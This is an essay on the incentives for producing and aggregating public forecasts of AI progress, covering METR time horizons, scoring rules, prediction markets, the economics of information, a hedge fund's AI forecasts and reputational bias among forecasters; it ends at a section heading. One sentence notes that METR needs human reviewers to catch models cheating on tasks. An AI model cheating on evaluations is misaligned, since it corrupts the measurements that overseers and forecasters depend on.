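# Incentives to produce and aggregate public forecasts of AI progress

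## What public forecasts of AI progress are and who supplies them

A public forecast of AI progress is a published probability or range for a future event in AI, free for anyone to use. The event may be a test score, the arrival of machines that can do most human work, or a later consequence, such as a fall in the number of employed bookkeepers. Many users do not work in AI research. The essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives the examples of a graduate choosing an industry and officials who must decide what job to retrain a displaced bookkeeper for when the training takes years.

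Published forecasts of when AI will reach or exceed human ability differ by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put human-level AI in the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between having such machines and using them everywhere, but the wording of the question evidently also has a large effect on the answers.

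### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast needs an event that outsiders can observe, a date by which it must happen, a probability, and a resolution source, which is the publication or dataset everyone agrees in advance to consult. Resolution means using that source to settle the question once the outcome is known. The claim "AI will soon transform software work" cannot turn out wrong because it does not define "transform" or "soon."

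Most attempts at a forecast fail because they don't specify an event that people can check. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives a deliberately silly example: whether AI will have caused sales of a breakfast cereal to double by 2030. No one can observe whether AI caused the increase, even though anyone can look up the sales. A question about whether official statistics will show employment in some occupation below a stated level works better, because a government agency publishes the number.

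A forecast can have a date and a probability and still lack a data source that could settle it. The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They think it will likely come in 2027. The forecast is fairly precise, but it depends on what a company would prefer in a situation it will never face, and no agency publishes data on that.

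### A worked question: 100 hours by June 2027

An invented question with a better source is whether a publicly released model will reach a 50% time horizon of 100 hours by 30 June 2027, according to METR's published estimate.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the estimates and describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses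 50%.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies between tasks at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

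Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend calculation is short:

- Doublings needed: log₂(100 ÷ 27) ≈ 1.89
- Time needed: 1.89 × 3.6 months ≈ 6.8 months

Counting from 20 November 2026, when METR published the figures, the trend reaches 100 hours in mid-June 2027, about two weeks before the deadline.

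Two weeks is a small margin. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring for most purposes, but here a doubling time 10% longer would push the crossing to early July and change the answer from yes to no.

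The level of the horizon is less certain than its growth. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. That was for an older set of about 230 tasks. In the newer set, most of the human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which equals a little over four months of growth at the current pace. The forecasting question depends on the number METR publishes, so a forecaster should not simply add this possible error to the uncertainty. An error that METR never notices would not change the answer, but one that it finds and corrects in April 2027 could decide it. METR corrected a mistake in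 its published measurements in March 2026.

METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some releases for lack of capacity. In mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without an estimate. A model with a 100-hour horizon released on 20 June might therefore not have an estimate by the 30th. But horizons jump when a company releases a new model rather than rising smoothly, so one strong release in the spring could pass 100 hours months before the deadline. Overall, the odds are near even, and a forecast of 45% or 60% would not be an obvious mistake.

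The wording still leaves unclear whether 30 June applies to the model's release or to METR's estimate, and whether the central estimate counts on its own, however wide the interval around it. The rule must also specify a version of the measurement. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimates for individual models shifted. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set too, and it has since built harder tasks. If those also become too easy to measure the best models before June, METR may publish no usable number near 100 hours, and the question's author should say beforehand what happens then.

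### Scores, prices and medians

Once a question has resolved, someone can grade the forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they actually believe. The most familiar is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

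where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives the 100-hour question 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if a model gets there and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if none does. A person who shrugs and says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

Squaring the error makes the rule proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so an honest report gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A forecaster who believes 60% expects 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.33 from reporting 90%. Scoring by the plain distance between p and o would reward exaggeration, because the same forecaster would expect 0.48 from reporting 60% and 0.40 from reporting 100%.

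In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract on the 100-hour question, for example, might pay $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. If it trades at 50 cents, a trader who believes the chance of a yes is 60% expects to make 10 cents per contract, before fees, and buys. Buying pushes the price up, and selling by people who think the chance is lower pushes it down. The price at which trading settles can be read, with some care, as a probability. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* notes that traders who buy contracts as insurance may bias the price, and that a crowd of hobbyists following one another can leave it unrelated to the underlying odds.

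An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one. Suppose five people give the 100-hour question 30%, 45%, 50%, 65% and 95%. The median is 50% and the average is 57%, which is higher mainly because of the 95% forecast. A market price is also an aggregate, weighted by how much money each person puts in.

### Who supplies the forecasts

Polymarket and Kalshi run the best-known real-money prediction markets and are funded mainly by trading fees and investors' capital. They need questions that people want to trade on, which are not always the ones a planner would pick. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* describes Polymarket's AI questions as coarse, such as which company will have the best model by the end of June.

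Manifold uses play money, and any user can write a question and settle it, so volunteers write and settle most of the questions. The company behind the site has depended on grants, investment and sales of the play currency.

Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities rather than trade, and the platform scores them and publishes an aggregate. Much of the funding comes from grants and from contracts with organisations that commission tournaments. Most of the forecasters are volunteers, but some tournaments offer prizes. In reply to the essay's remark that Metaculus contests offer small financial incentives, a Metaculus employee said its tournament on AI and jobs had a $35,000 prize pool, with $30,000 for accuracy and $5,000 for good comments. Metaculus also pays a team of "Pro Forecasters" to take part.

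Expert panels and surveys depend on grants. AI Impacts, a small research group, ran the survey of researchers that produced the 2047 and 2116 medians. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that answers new questions every month. Its members are AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate.

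The panel's forecasts can become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test had only fifteen problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five, so the experts' median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. On such a short test, a few problems make a large difference to the score, and it would be harsh to judge the panel on this result alone. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Panelists also disagreed considerably, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least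 60% by 2030.

Some research groups publish their own estimates and rely mostly on grants and donations. Epoch AI, which also takes on contract work, tracks computing power and test results. In one analysis, it found that progress had sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, but warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR mainly measures current AI models, but according to a progress report by METR (2026), one of its researchers has also published a forecasting model of when AI will do nearly all AI research and development.

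The AI Futures Project makes forecasts professionally and reports when they are wrong. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues later interpreted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as implying a 1.7-fold speed-up. They said their model had been wrong and moved their forecast dates earlier.

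These groups build on one another's work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. The METR researcher's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's, so if the two models agree, that is weaker confirmation than if they had been developed independently.

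### Free to use, costly to make

These forecasts are all free or cheap to read, and one person reading them doesn't stop anyone else from doing so, which makes them what economists call public goods. But they take a lot of work to produce. METR needed about 1,000 runs on its earlier tasks to measure a single model, plus human reviewers to catch cases where the model had cheated, and this only produces the result used to settle a forecasting question. Forecasters still have to gather information by reading, testing, modelling and interviewing people. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues that the financial incentives are too weak for experts to put in that effort on detailed questions. Grants have covered part of the gap, but they can stop, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has closed its Forecasting Fund.

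The people who could forecast most easily often have the most reason to keep quiet. An employee who has seen the test results of an unreleased model may know more about the 100-hour question than any outside modeller can work out. Sarma and colleagues expect AI companies to hesitate even to share measurements of how far AI is automating their research, because of concerns about competitors, regulators and reputation. When Anthropic gave METR unusual access for an October assessment, it kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

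## Working out who gains from a forecast

A forecast is worth something to a person or organisation if it might change what they do. Suppose an examination board sets its computing students a long take-home project. If a public model with a 100-hour time horizon appears by 30 June 2027, so many students will use it to do the project that the board will have to cancel the marks and re-examine everyone, at a cost of $100,000. Redesigning the project beforehand costs $40,000 and removes the risk.

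At a probability of 50%, doing nothing costs the board $50,000 on average, so it pays $40,000 for the redesign. Now imagine that it could first buy some research, which would move the probability to either 70% or 30%, equally often:

- At 70%, doing nothing would cost $70,000 on average, so the board redesigns the project for $40,000.
- At 30%, doing nothing costs $30,000 on average, so the board leaves the project alone.
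- Expected cost with the research: (0.5 × $40,000) + (0.5 × $30,000) = $35,000.

The research lowers the expected cost from $40,000 to $35,000, so it is worth $5,000 to the board. All the gain comes from the 30% case, because at 70% the board does what it would have done anyway. Research that could only move the probability to 55% or 45% would be worth nothing, because the board redesigns the project whenever the probability is above 40%. A perfect forecast would be worth $20,000, because the board would pay for the redesign only in the half of cases that need it.

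The board won't pay $50,000 for research that is worth $5,000 to it, and it wouldn't pay $50,000 for a perfect forecast either. But if 100 boards face the same choice, the research is worth $500,000 to them together, ten times its cost. This is the basic case for treating forecasts as public goods and paying for them collectively.

The forecaster could try to sell the result to all 100 boards for $500 each, but the result is a single number, and the first buyer can pass it on by email. Any price above zero also excludes someone who would have benefited, such as a small board for which the research is worth only $300, even though letting one more board read the forecast costs nothing. Arrow (1959), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this problem for inventions and argued that a society could avoid it by rewarding the inventor separately from any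 charge to users. A grant for a free forecast does roughly that.

Governments have much larger decisions of this kind to make. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives the example of extending unemployment insurance for workers in a particular industry. Whether to do this, and for how long, depends on whether the workers are between jobs or their occupation is disappearing. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, compares AI forecasts with climate models such as DICE, which William Nordhaus built to study the costs of warming and of preventing it. Siegmann expects the comparison to be imperfect because AI may develop faster than the climate changes, is harder to quantify, and experts will probably disagree more about it. If progress accelerates sharply once AI can do AI research, governments have to prepare beforehand, and a forecast that arrives during the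 acceleration may be too late to use.

### Making money from knowing early

The examination board gains by avoiding a real loss, but a trader can gain from the same forecast without anyone avoiding a loss. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) distinguished foreknowledge, which is early knowledge of something everyone will eventually learn, from discovery, which reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden. His example of foreknowledge is knowing next year's weather. An early answer to the 100-hour question is also foreknowledge, because everyone will know the answer by the summer of 2027.

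Hirshleifer imagined a community in which everyone owns claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is wet and 80 units if it is dry. People can trade these claims now, at 0.3 units of present corn for each wet-year unit and 0.5 for each dry-year unit. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be wet can sell their 80 dry-year claims, which will turn out to be worthless, for 40 units of present corn and use it to buy about 133 more wet-year claims. They end up with about 333 units instead of 200, but the total amount of corn hasn't changed, so the extra 133 units come from the other traders. If everyone had learned the truth at once, prices would have moved immediately and everyone would have kept what they started with. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the information.

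The result changes when people can act on what they learn. In Hirshleifer's second version, each person can give up one unit of corn now for 25 more units in a wet year or 24 more in a dry one. At the old prices, the dry-year crop is worth 12 units and the wet-year crop 7.5, so everyone plants for a dry year. Even someone who secretly knows the year will be wet plants for a dry one, because the dry-year crop is worth more and they can sell their claim to it before anyone finds out. People plant the right crop only when the information becomes public.

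The trader has a reason to keep the forecast secret while buying wet-year claims. Once they hold the claims, they profit from making the forecast public, because the price rises when other people learn the truth.

Competition to know things first can also waste money. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of knowledge about which horse to breed from. An owner who is sure of having the fastest horse might expect to win $90 by betting on it, which is not enough to pay for the race. But several owners who are each sure of their own horse will share the cost, spending $100 in total to learn something worth $5.

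Traders in AI shares are in a similar position. Knowing METR's next estimate an hour before everyone else could be worth a lot to them, but it would be useless to the examination board, which needs months to redesign a project. Ten investment funds may each build much the same model of AI progress and keep it private, while nobody pays for a version that the board can read. Information about AI can therefore be overproduced in private and underproduced in public. But Hirshleifer concluded that once people can act on the information, private spending on it may be either too high or too low.

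Publishing a forecast can also do some harm. Hirshleifer showed that cautious people might pay to keep a forecast secret until they finish trading, because an early announcement exposes them to a loss they could have shared. While the outcome is uncertain, a bookkeeper could in principle insure against losing work to AI, but once a reliable forecast that the job will disappear is public, no insurer will sell the policy at a reasonable price.

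### Investors: the case of Situational Awareness

The best-documented investor of this kind is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI would soon match human intelligence, and at the same time launched a hedge fund with the same name. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*, reported that the fund hired Carl Shulman, a well-known AI forecaster, as its director of research. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and it had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

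Aschenbrenner openly linked his forecast to making money. In a podcast interview tied to the launch, he said investors could perhaps make 100 times their money if markets priced in human-level AI the next day. This fits Hirshleifer's account of a trader who invests based on a view and then wants others to adopt it. Other motives could explain the essay, though. A new fund needs clients, and the essay was good advertising. Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at Anthropic, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner wanted the fund to give him a credible voice in finance. Some AI safety researchers thought he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch.

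The essay was useful to the public, whatever the motive for writing it. An AI governance expert told Goldman that its ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies, so its main achievement was explaining them to outsiders.

The fund's later forecasts were less public. On 24 November 2026 Aschenbrenner sent his investors a letter of more than 160 pages predicting "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the public can read the letter only because a stock analyst posted it online. In the fund's internal model, 2027 alone brings between two and six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article from Tencent's technology news service.

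The letter's inputs included METR's public estimate of how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic and figures from AI companies on how much research their AI agents do. The fund could use METR's measurements for free, but METR and everyone else had no access to the fund's model until the leak. The letter predicts that the leading AI companies will together have annualised revenue above $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which is easy to check. It will be harder to agree on whether "full-on superintelligence" has arrived.

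A fund has good reasons to be careful about what it reveals. American rules require large investors to disclose their holdings every quarter, but these filings cover only bets that US-listed shares will rise, not bets that prices will fall, derivatives or foreign investments (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, Aschenbrenner's rivals still worked out enough about his positions to hurt him. He had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). When AI-related shares fell, other traders bet against the ones he held, expecting his lenders to force him to sell. He eventually sold most of his public portfolio to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, at more than 10% below the market price.

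These losses show that investment returns are a poor measure of a forecast's quality. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. An investor with $100 in the fund in January would have had about $539 at the end of June and $188.50 three months later. Share prices also depend on interest rates, competition between chipmakers, and what other investors already expect, and borrowing magnifies every movement, so the fund could fall this far without Aschenbrenner's view of AI progress becoming any less accurate.

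Hirshleifer had seen this problem in the career of Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and made little from the patent. Whitney knew before anyone else that cotton was about to become cheaper to process, and could have traded on that knowledge. But he could not be sure that the price of cotton would fall, because many other things affected it. Someone who knew for certain that a model would reach 100 hours by June 2027 would have similar trouble choosing which shares to buy.

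### AI companies that forecast for themselves

AI companies need forecasts more than anyone else. A company that orders chips and data centres years in advance has to guess how good its models will be when the hardware is ready, and $50,000 of research is a trivial expense next to that order. It can also run experiments that outsiders can't. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their results, and used it to forecast how well the full model would predict text. The forecast was accurate, even though the small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

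The same report left out GPT-4's size and the amount of computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could therefore learn that OpenAI was good at forecasting its own models without learning enough to make the forecasts themselves. Siegmann observed in mid-2023 that most leading AI companies seemed to have stopped sharing what they knew about improving capabilities, to avoid a race or the spread of dangerous technology.

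Companies publish some of their expectations. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might completely fail to meet these goals, but that the public ought to know about them because the effects could be so large.

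Both statements also helped the companies. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI within two years came in a document recommending government policies on security and energy, and it made those policies look urgent. OpenAI's goals might attract researchers and investors. A goal also differs slightly from a forecast. Managers often set targets they expect to miss about half the time or more, because such targets make people work harder. OpenAI's March 2028 goal may therefore not be its median estimate.

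The evidence behind a company's forecast is usually more useful to competitors than the predicted date. That would explain why Anthropic cut material from METR's October 2026 assessment. A company will tend to publish a forecast when it wants to influence policy, raise money or recruit staff, and to withhold the data that would let others test the forecast. Its employees can also use the data for their own purposes, including trading on it.

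### Forecasting for a reputation

Unlike investors and AI companies with private forecasts, many public forecasters don't lose money when they are wrong. They gain attention, jobs, clients or grants, and accuracy affects these rewards only if somebody checks the forecasts. Economists have studied the resulting incentives mostly in forecasts of economic growth and inflation, where hundreds of professionals predict the same number every year.

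In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), Laster, Bennett and Geoum assumed that forecasters have two kinds of customer. Regular users follow forecasters' accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. An earlier version of the paper defined a forecaster's pay as a base wage, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error, plus a bonus shared among everyone who gets the answer exactly right.

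The forecasters all report the same number, their best estimate, if only the penalty matters, but they spread out if only the bonus matters. Imagine ten forecasters who all see a 50% chance that a public model will first reach 100 hours in the first half of 2027, a 30% chance that this will happen in the second half, and a 20% chance that it will happen later. Those who forecast correctly split a $10,000 prize.

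If all ten choose the first half of 2027, each has a 50% chance of getting $1,000, which is worth $500 on average. Someone who switches to "later" has a 20% chance of winning the whole $10,000, which is worth $2,000. Forecasters keep switching until five choose the first half, three choose the second and two choose later. Each choice is then worth $1,000 on average, and nobody gains by switching. The forecasters appear to disagree, even though they all believe the same thing.

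The group as a whole is still informative, because the spread of its forecasts matches the true probabilities. Readers learn the right odds if they look at all ten forecasts, but may be badly misled if they follow only one.

Laster and colleagues tested the idea on twenty years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that surveys professional forecasters. Independent forecasters, who gain the most from publicity, strayed furthest from the average, while those at banks and industrial companies, whose employers use the numbers for planning, stayed closest to it. *Business Week* printed a profile and photograph of the previous year's most accurate economist, and the newsletter held a dinner for its winner. Straying was also fairly safe, because reporters had little reason to embarrass the losers, who might then have stopped taking part.

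A forecaster can also have the opposite incentive, to stay too close to the consensus, when an audience is judging how well informed the forecaster is. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed both incentives in 2006, and *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combined them with plain bias in a single model.

Suppose the public consensus is that the best time horizon METR publishes by 30 June 2027 will be 80 hours. A forecaster's own research points to 120 hours, and she trusts the research and the consensus equally, so her honest forecast is 100. If she reports 100, an audience that expects honesty will infer that her research pointed to 120. But she expects the outcome to be around 100, so she would look better informed if the audience believed her research had pointed to 100. To create that impression, she has to report 90, halfway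 between 80 and 100. An audience that understands this will stop trusting the exact figure, and she will convey only something vaguer, such as "somewhat above the consensus".

In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, she would instead exaggerate and report perhaps 110. Going slightly above her honest estimate hardly reduces her chance of being close to the outcome, and it moves her further from the many rivals near 80. So forecasters shade towards the consensus when a careful audience is judging their ability, and exaggerate their differences from it when there is a prize for coming first.

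Shading should be weaker when the consensus is weak. If the forecaster in the example gave the consensus only a tenth of the weight, her honest forecast would be 116 hours, and the same reasoning would lead her to report about 112. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found a similar effect in a laboratory experiment, where people whose reputation depended on seeming well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasting, where published dates differ by decades and there isn't much of a consensus.

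The evidence from real forecasters is mixed. According to Laster and colleagues, Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann looked for this sort of strategic behaviour in Treasury bill forecasts and did not find it. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual inflation forecasters revise their forecasts too much when news arrives, which looks like exaggeration. But people who don't call themselves professional forecasters do the same, and they have less of a reputation to protect, so some of the overreaction is probably an ordinary mistake.

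### Executives, scenario writers and academics

No one has a twenty-year record of AI forecasts sorted by employer, so individual cases have to do. They fit the models unevenly.

Company executives are the clearest example of plain bias. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, which found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito could not tell whether this bias was deliberate. Political affiliation can also bias forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes research by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert on American economists. When a Republican was president, Republican-affiliated forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic-affiliated ones did, which made the Republican-affiliated forecasters less accurate.

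An AI executive who predicts rapid progress is predicting that the company's product will become very valuable. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, that was not true of the software industry as a whole. In October he said that it was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He hadn't originally specified whose code he meant, so there was no way to settle whether he had been right. A forecaster who benefits from attention has little reason to remove such ambiguity.

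However, subtracting a fixed amount from every executive's forecast would be a mistake. The experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had no product to sell, and they still expected too little progress on several tests. Executives also see unreleased models. Their incentives are a reason to ask for evidence, but not enough to tell whether a forecast is too high or too low, or by how much.

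Scenario writers depend heavily on attention. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about one possible future. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI at the time, but his median was 2028. Choosing the most likely year is sensible when only an exact answer counts, and it makes a better title, but the median and the range around it are more useful for planning a budget. The group also wants governments to prepare for rapid progress, so an early date helps its cause.

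The AI Futures Project's later behaviour fits the publicity model much less well. It moved its dates later at the end of 2025, which made its scenario look less urgent, and earlier again in 2026. It also pointed out that it had wrongly predicted how much AI would be speeding up research by November. An independent forecaster who only wanted publicity would not have mentioned the error. The project may have done so because its readers include other forecasters and the people who fund such work. Like the regular users in Laster and colleagues' model, these readers follow forecasters' accuracy closely, so they would probably have noticed the error anyway.

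Academics have the weakest reason to forecast. Universities reward published papers, and a well-calibrated forecast about bookkeepers' jobs in 2029 usually doesn't count as one. Those who do forecast face different incentives as their careers progress. Laster and colleagues cite a study by Owen Lamont that found economic forecasters moved further from the consensus as they gained experience. A famous professor can risk an eccentric forecast that might make a junior researcher look ignorant.

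Two well-known AI forecasts fit this description, and they lean in opposite directions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and Hinton later said that he had been wrong about the timing. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years, far less than many other economists expected. That forecast has years left to run. Both men were eminent enough for their reputations to survive a wrong forecast, but they worked in different fields and used different evidence, so it is hard to tell from these examples how much of their boldness came from incentives.

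### Bets and track records

Hirshleifer noticed that someone with valuable foreknowledge will have trouble selling it, because anyone can claim to know the future. A public bet makes the claim more believable. If one person gives the 100-hour question 60% and another gives it 40%, they can each stake $1,000 at even odds, and both will expect to gain $200. Someone who doesn't believe the forecast they state will expect to lose money, and may decline to bet.

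Bets can discourage people from saying things they don't believe, but they have two limits as a way of producing forecasts. Accepting an even bet shows only that someone thinks the probability is above 50%, which could mean 55% or 95%. Bets also pay too little to fund a research programme, since an expected gain of $200 covers a few hours of reading at most.

A forecaster can also stake only their reputation. In February 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded a disagreement about whether, by the end of 2025, an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance and Christiano less than 8%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

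Yudkowsky was closer, but only modestly. If we take their forecasts as exactly 16% and 8%, their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85, both bad. Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had also given less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in the contest, and neither of the two systems solved it, so a question about that problem would have favoured him.

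A long track record is much better evidence than one result, but it may need to be very long. Compare a forecaster who always says 50% with one who can correctly tell which events have a 60% chance and which have 40%. The better forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the other (lower is better). Luck moves the difference by about 0.1 on each question, so nearly 400 independent questions are needed for the average gap to be twice its typical random error. If the better forecaster can correctly identify 80% and 20% chances, about 30 questions are enough.

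The record also has to include every forecast. A forecaster who makes fifty predictions and later reminds people of only the best five will look very accurate, and the press coverage that Laster and colleagues described has the same effect. The usual remedy is to publish each forecast with its date and probability before the outcome is known, on a site where the author can't delete it. The AI Futures Project's mistaken forecast of the speed-up in AI research was useful because the project had written down a probability three months earlier.

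Even a forecaster's complete record on AI can mislead, because the questions are not independent. If AI progresses faster in one year than most people expected, a forecaster who always predicts fast progress will be right about test scores, time horizons, revenue and chip sales. Fifty correct answers of that kind may be closer to one good guess than to fifty as evidence of skill.

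## Paying through a prediction market

A bet between two people rarely pays for much research, but a prediction market lets one person bet against many others. Suppose contracts on the 100-hour question trade at 50 cents, and a trader's research raises her estimate to 70%. She expects to make 20 cents on each contract she buys, before fees. If the research cost $5,000, she needs to buy 25,000 contracts to cover it on average.

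If a trader's research lets her buy contracts for 20 cents less than they are worth, all of her profit comes from the people who sell them to her. A prediction market only moves money between its traders, and the platform usually takes a fee, so the traders lose money as a group. Research is therefore profitable only if some traders are willing to keep losing money.

A prediction market also needs enough traders. *Why prediction markets aren’t popular* (Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish, Works in Progress, 2024) describes a trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents. If buying $100 worth pushes the price up to 60 cents, she has no reason to buy more. Even if she got all 200 contracts at 50 cents, she would expect to make only $20, and she would have to fill in another tax form.

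### Savers, gamblers and informed traders

Whitaker and Mazlish sort the people who trade in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who try to profit from better analysis.

Savers buy shares to pay for things like retirement. They expect companies to grow, so they can profit without outwitting other traders, and they don't mind paying slightly more than the best price. Skilled traders compete for that small surplus, which pushes prices towards what the shares are worth. Prediction markets don't attract savers, because one trader's gain is always another's loss.

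Gamblers accept losses in exchange for excitement, and they don't like waiting for it. In late March 2024, they had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. A contract on how many bookkeepers will have jobs in 2029 would probably attract few gamblers, because it takes longer to resolve than a bet on Wimbledon and interests fewer people.

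Without savers and gamblers, sharps can only trade with one another. Whitaker and Mazlish compare this to sitting at a poker table where all the other players are champions. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the extreme case, known as the no-trade theorem, in 1982.

Suppose two traders both start at 50% on the 100-hour question. One does some research and offers to buy contracts at 55 cents. The other knows she is rational, so he infers that she has learned something that makes them worth more than 55 cents, and he refuses to sell. If she raises her offer to 65 cents, he infers that they are worth more than that and refuses again. She can't earn anything from the research, so she has no reason to do it.

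The theorem assumes that all traders are rational, that they know this about one another, and that nobody has any other reason to trade. Whitaker and Mazlish accept that no real market meets these conditions, but they expect a market to get closer to them as savers and gamblers leave.

Another reason to trade is hedging, which means buying a contract as insurance. A company that earns euros and pays its staff in dollars will accept a slightly bad price for a contract that protects it if the euro falls. The sharp who sells the contract expects a profit, and the company gets its protection. Whitaker and Mazlish doubted that hedging would bring much trading to prediction markets. They thought businesses mostly want protection from movements in financial prices, whatever the cause, and banks already sell that. Kalshi's three most popular markets in spring 2024 were all about American interest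 rates, which people could already bet on elsewhere.

### The boom in fast bets

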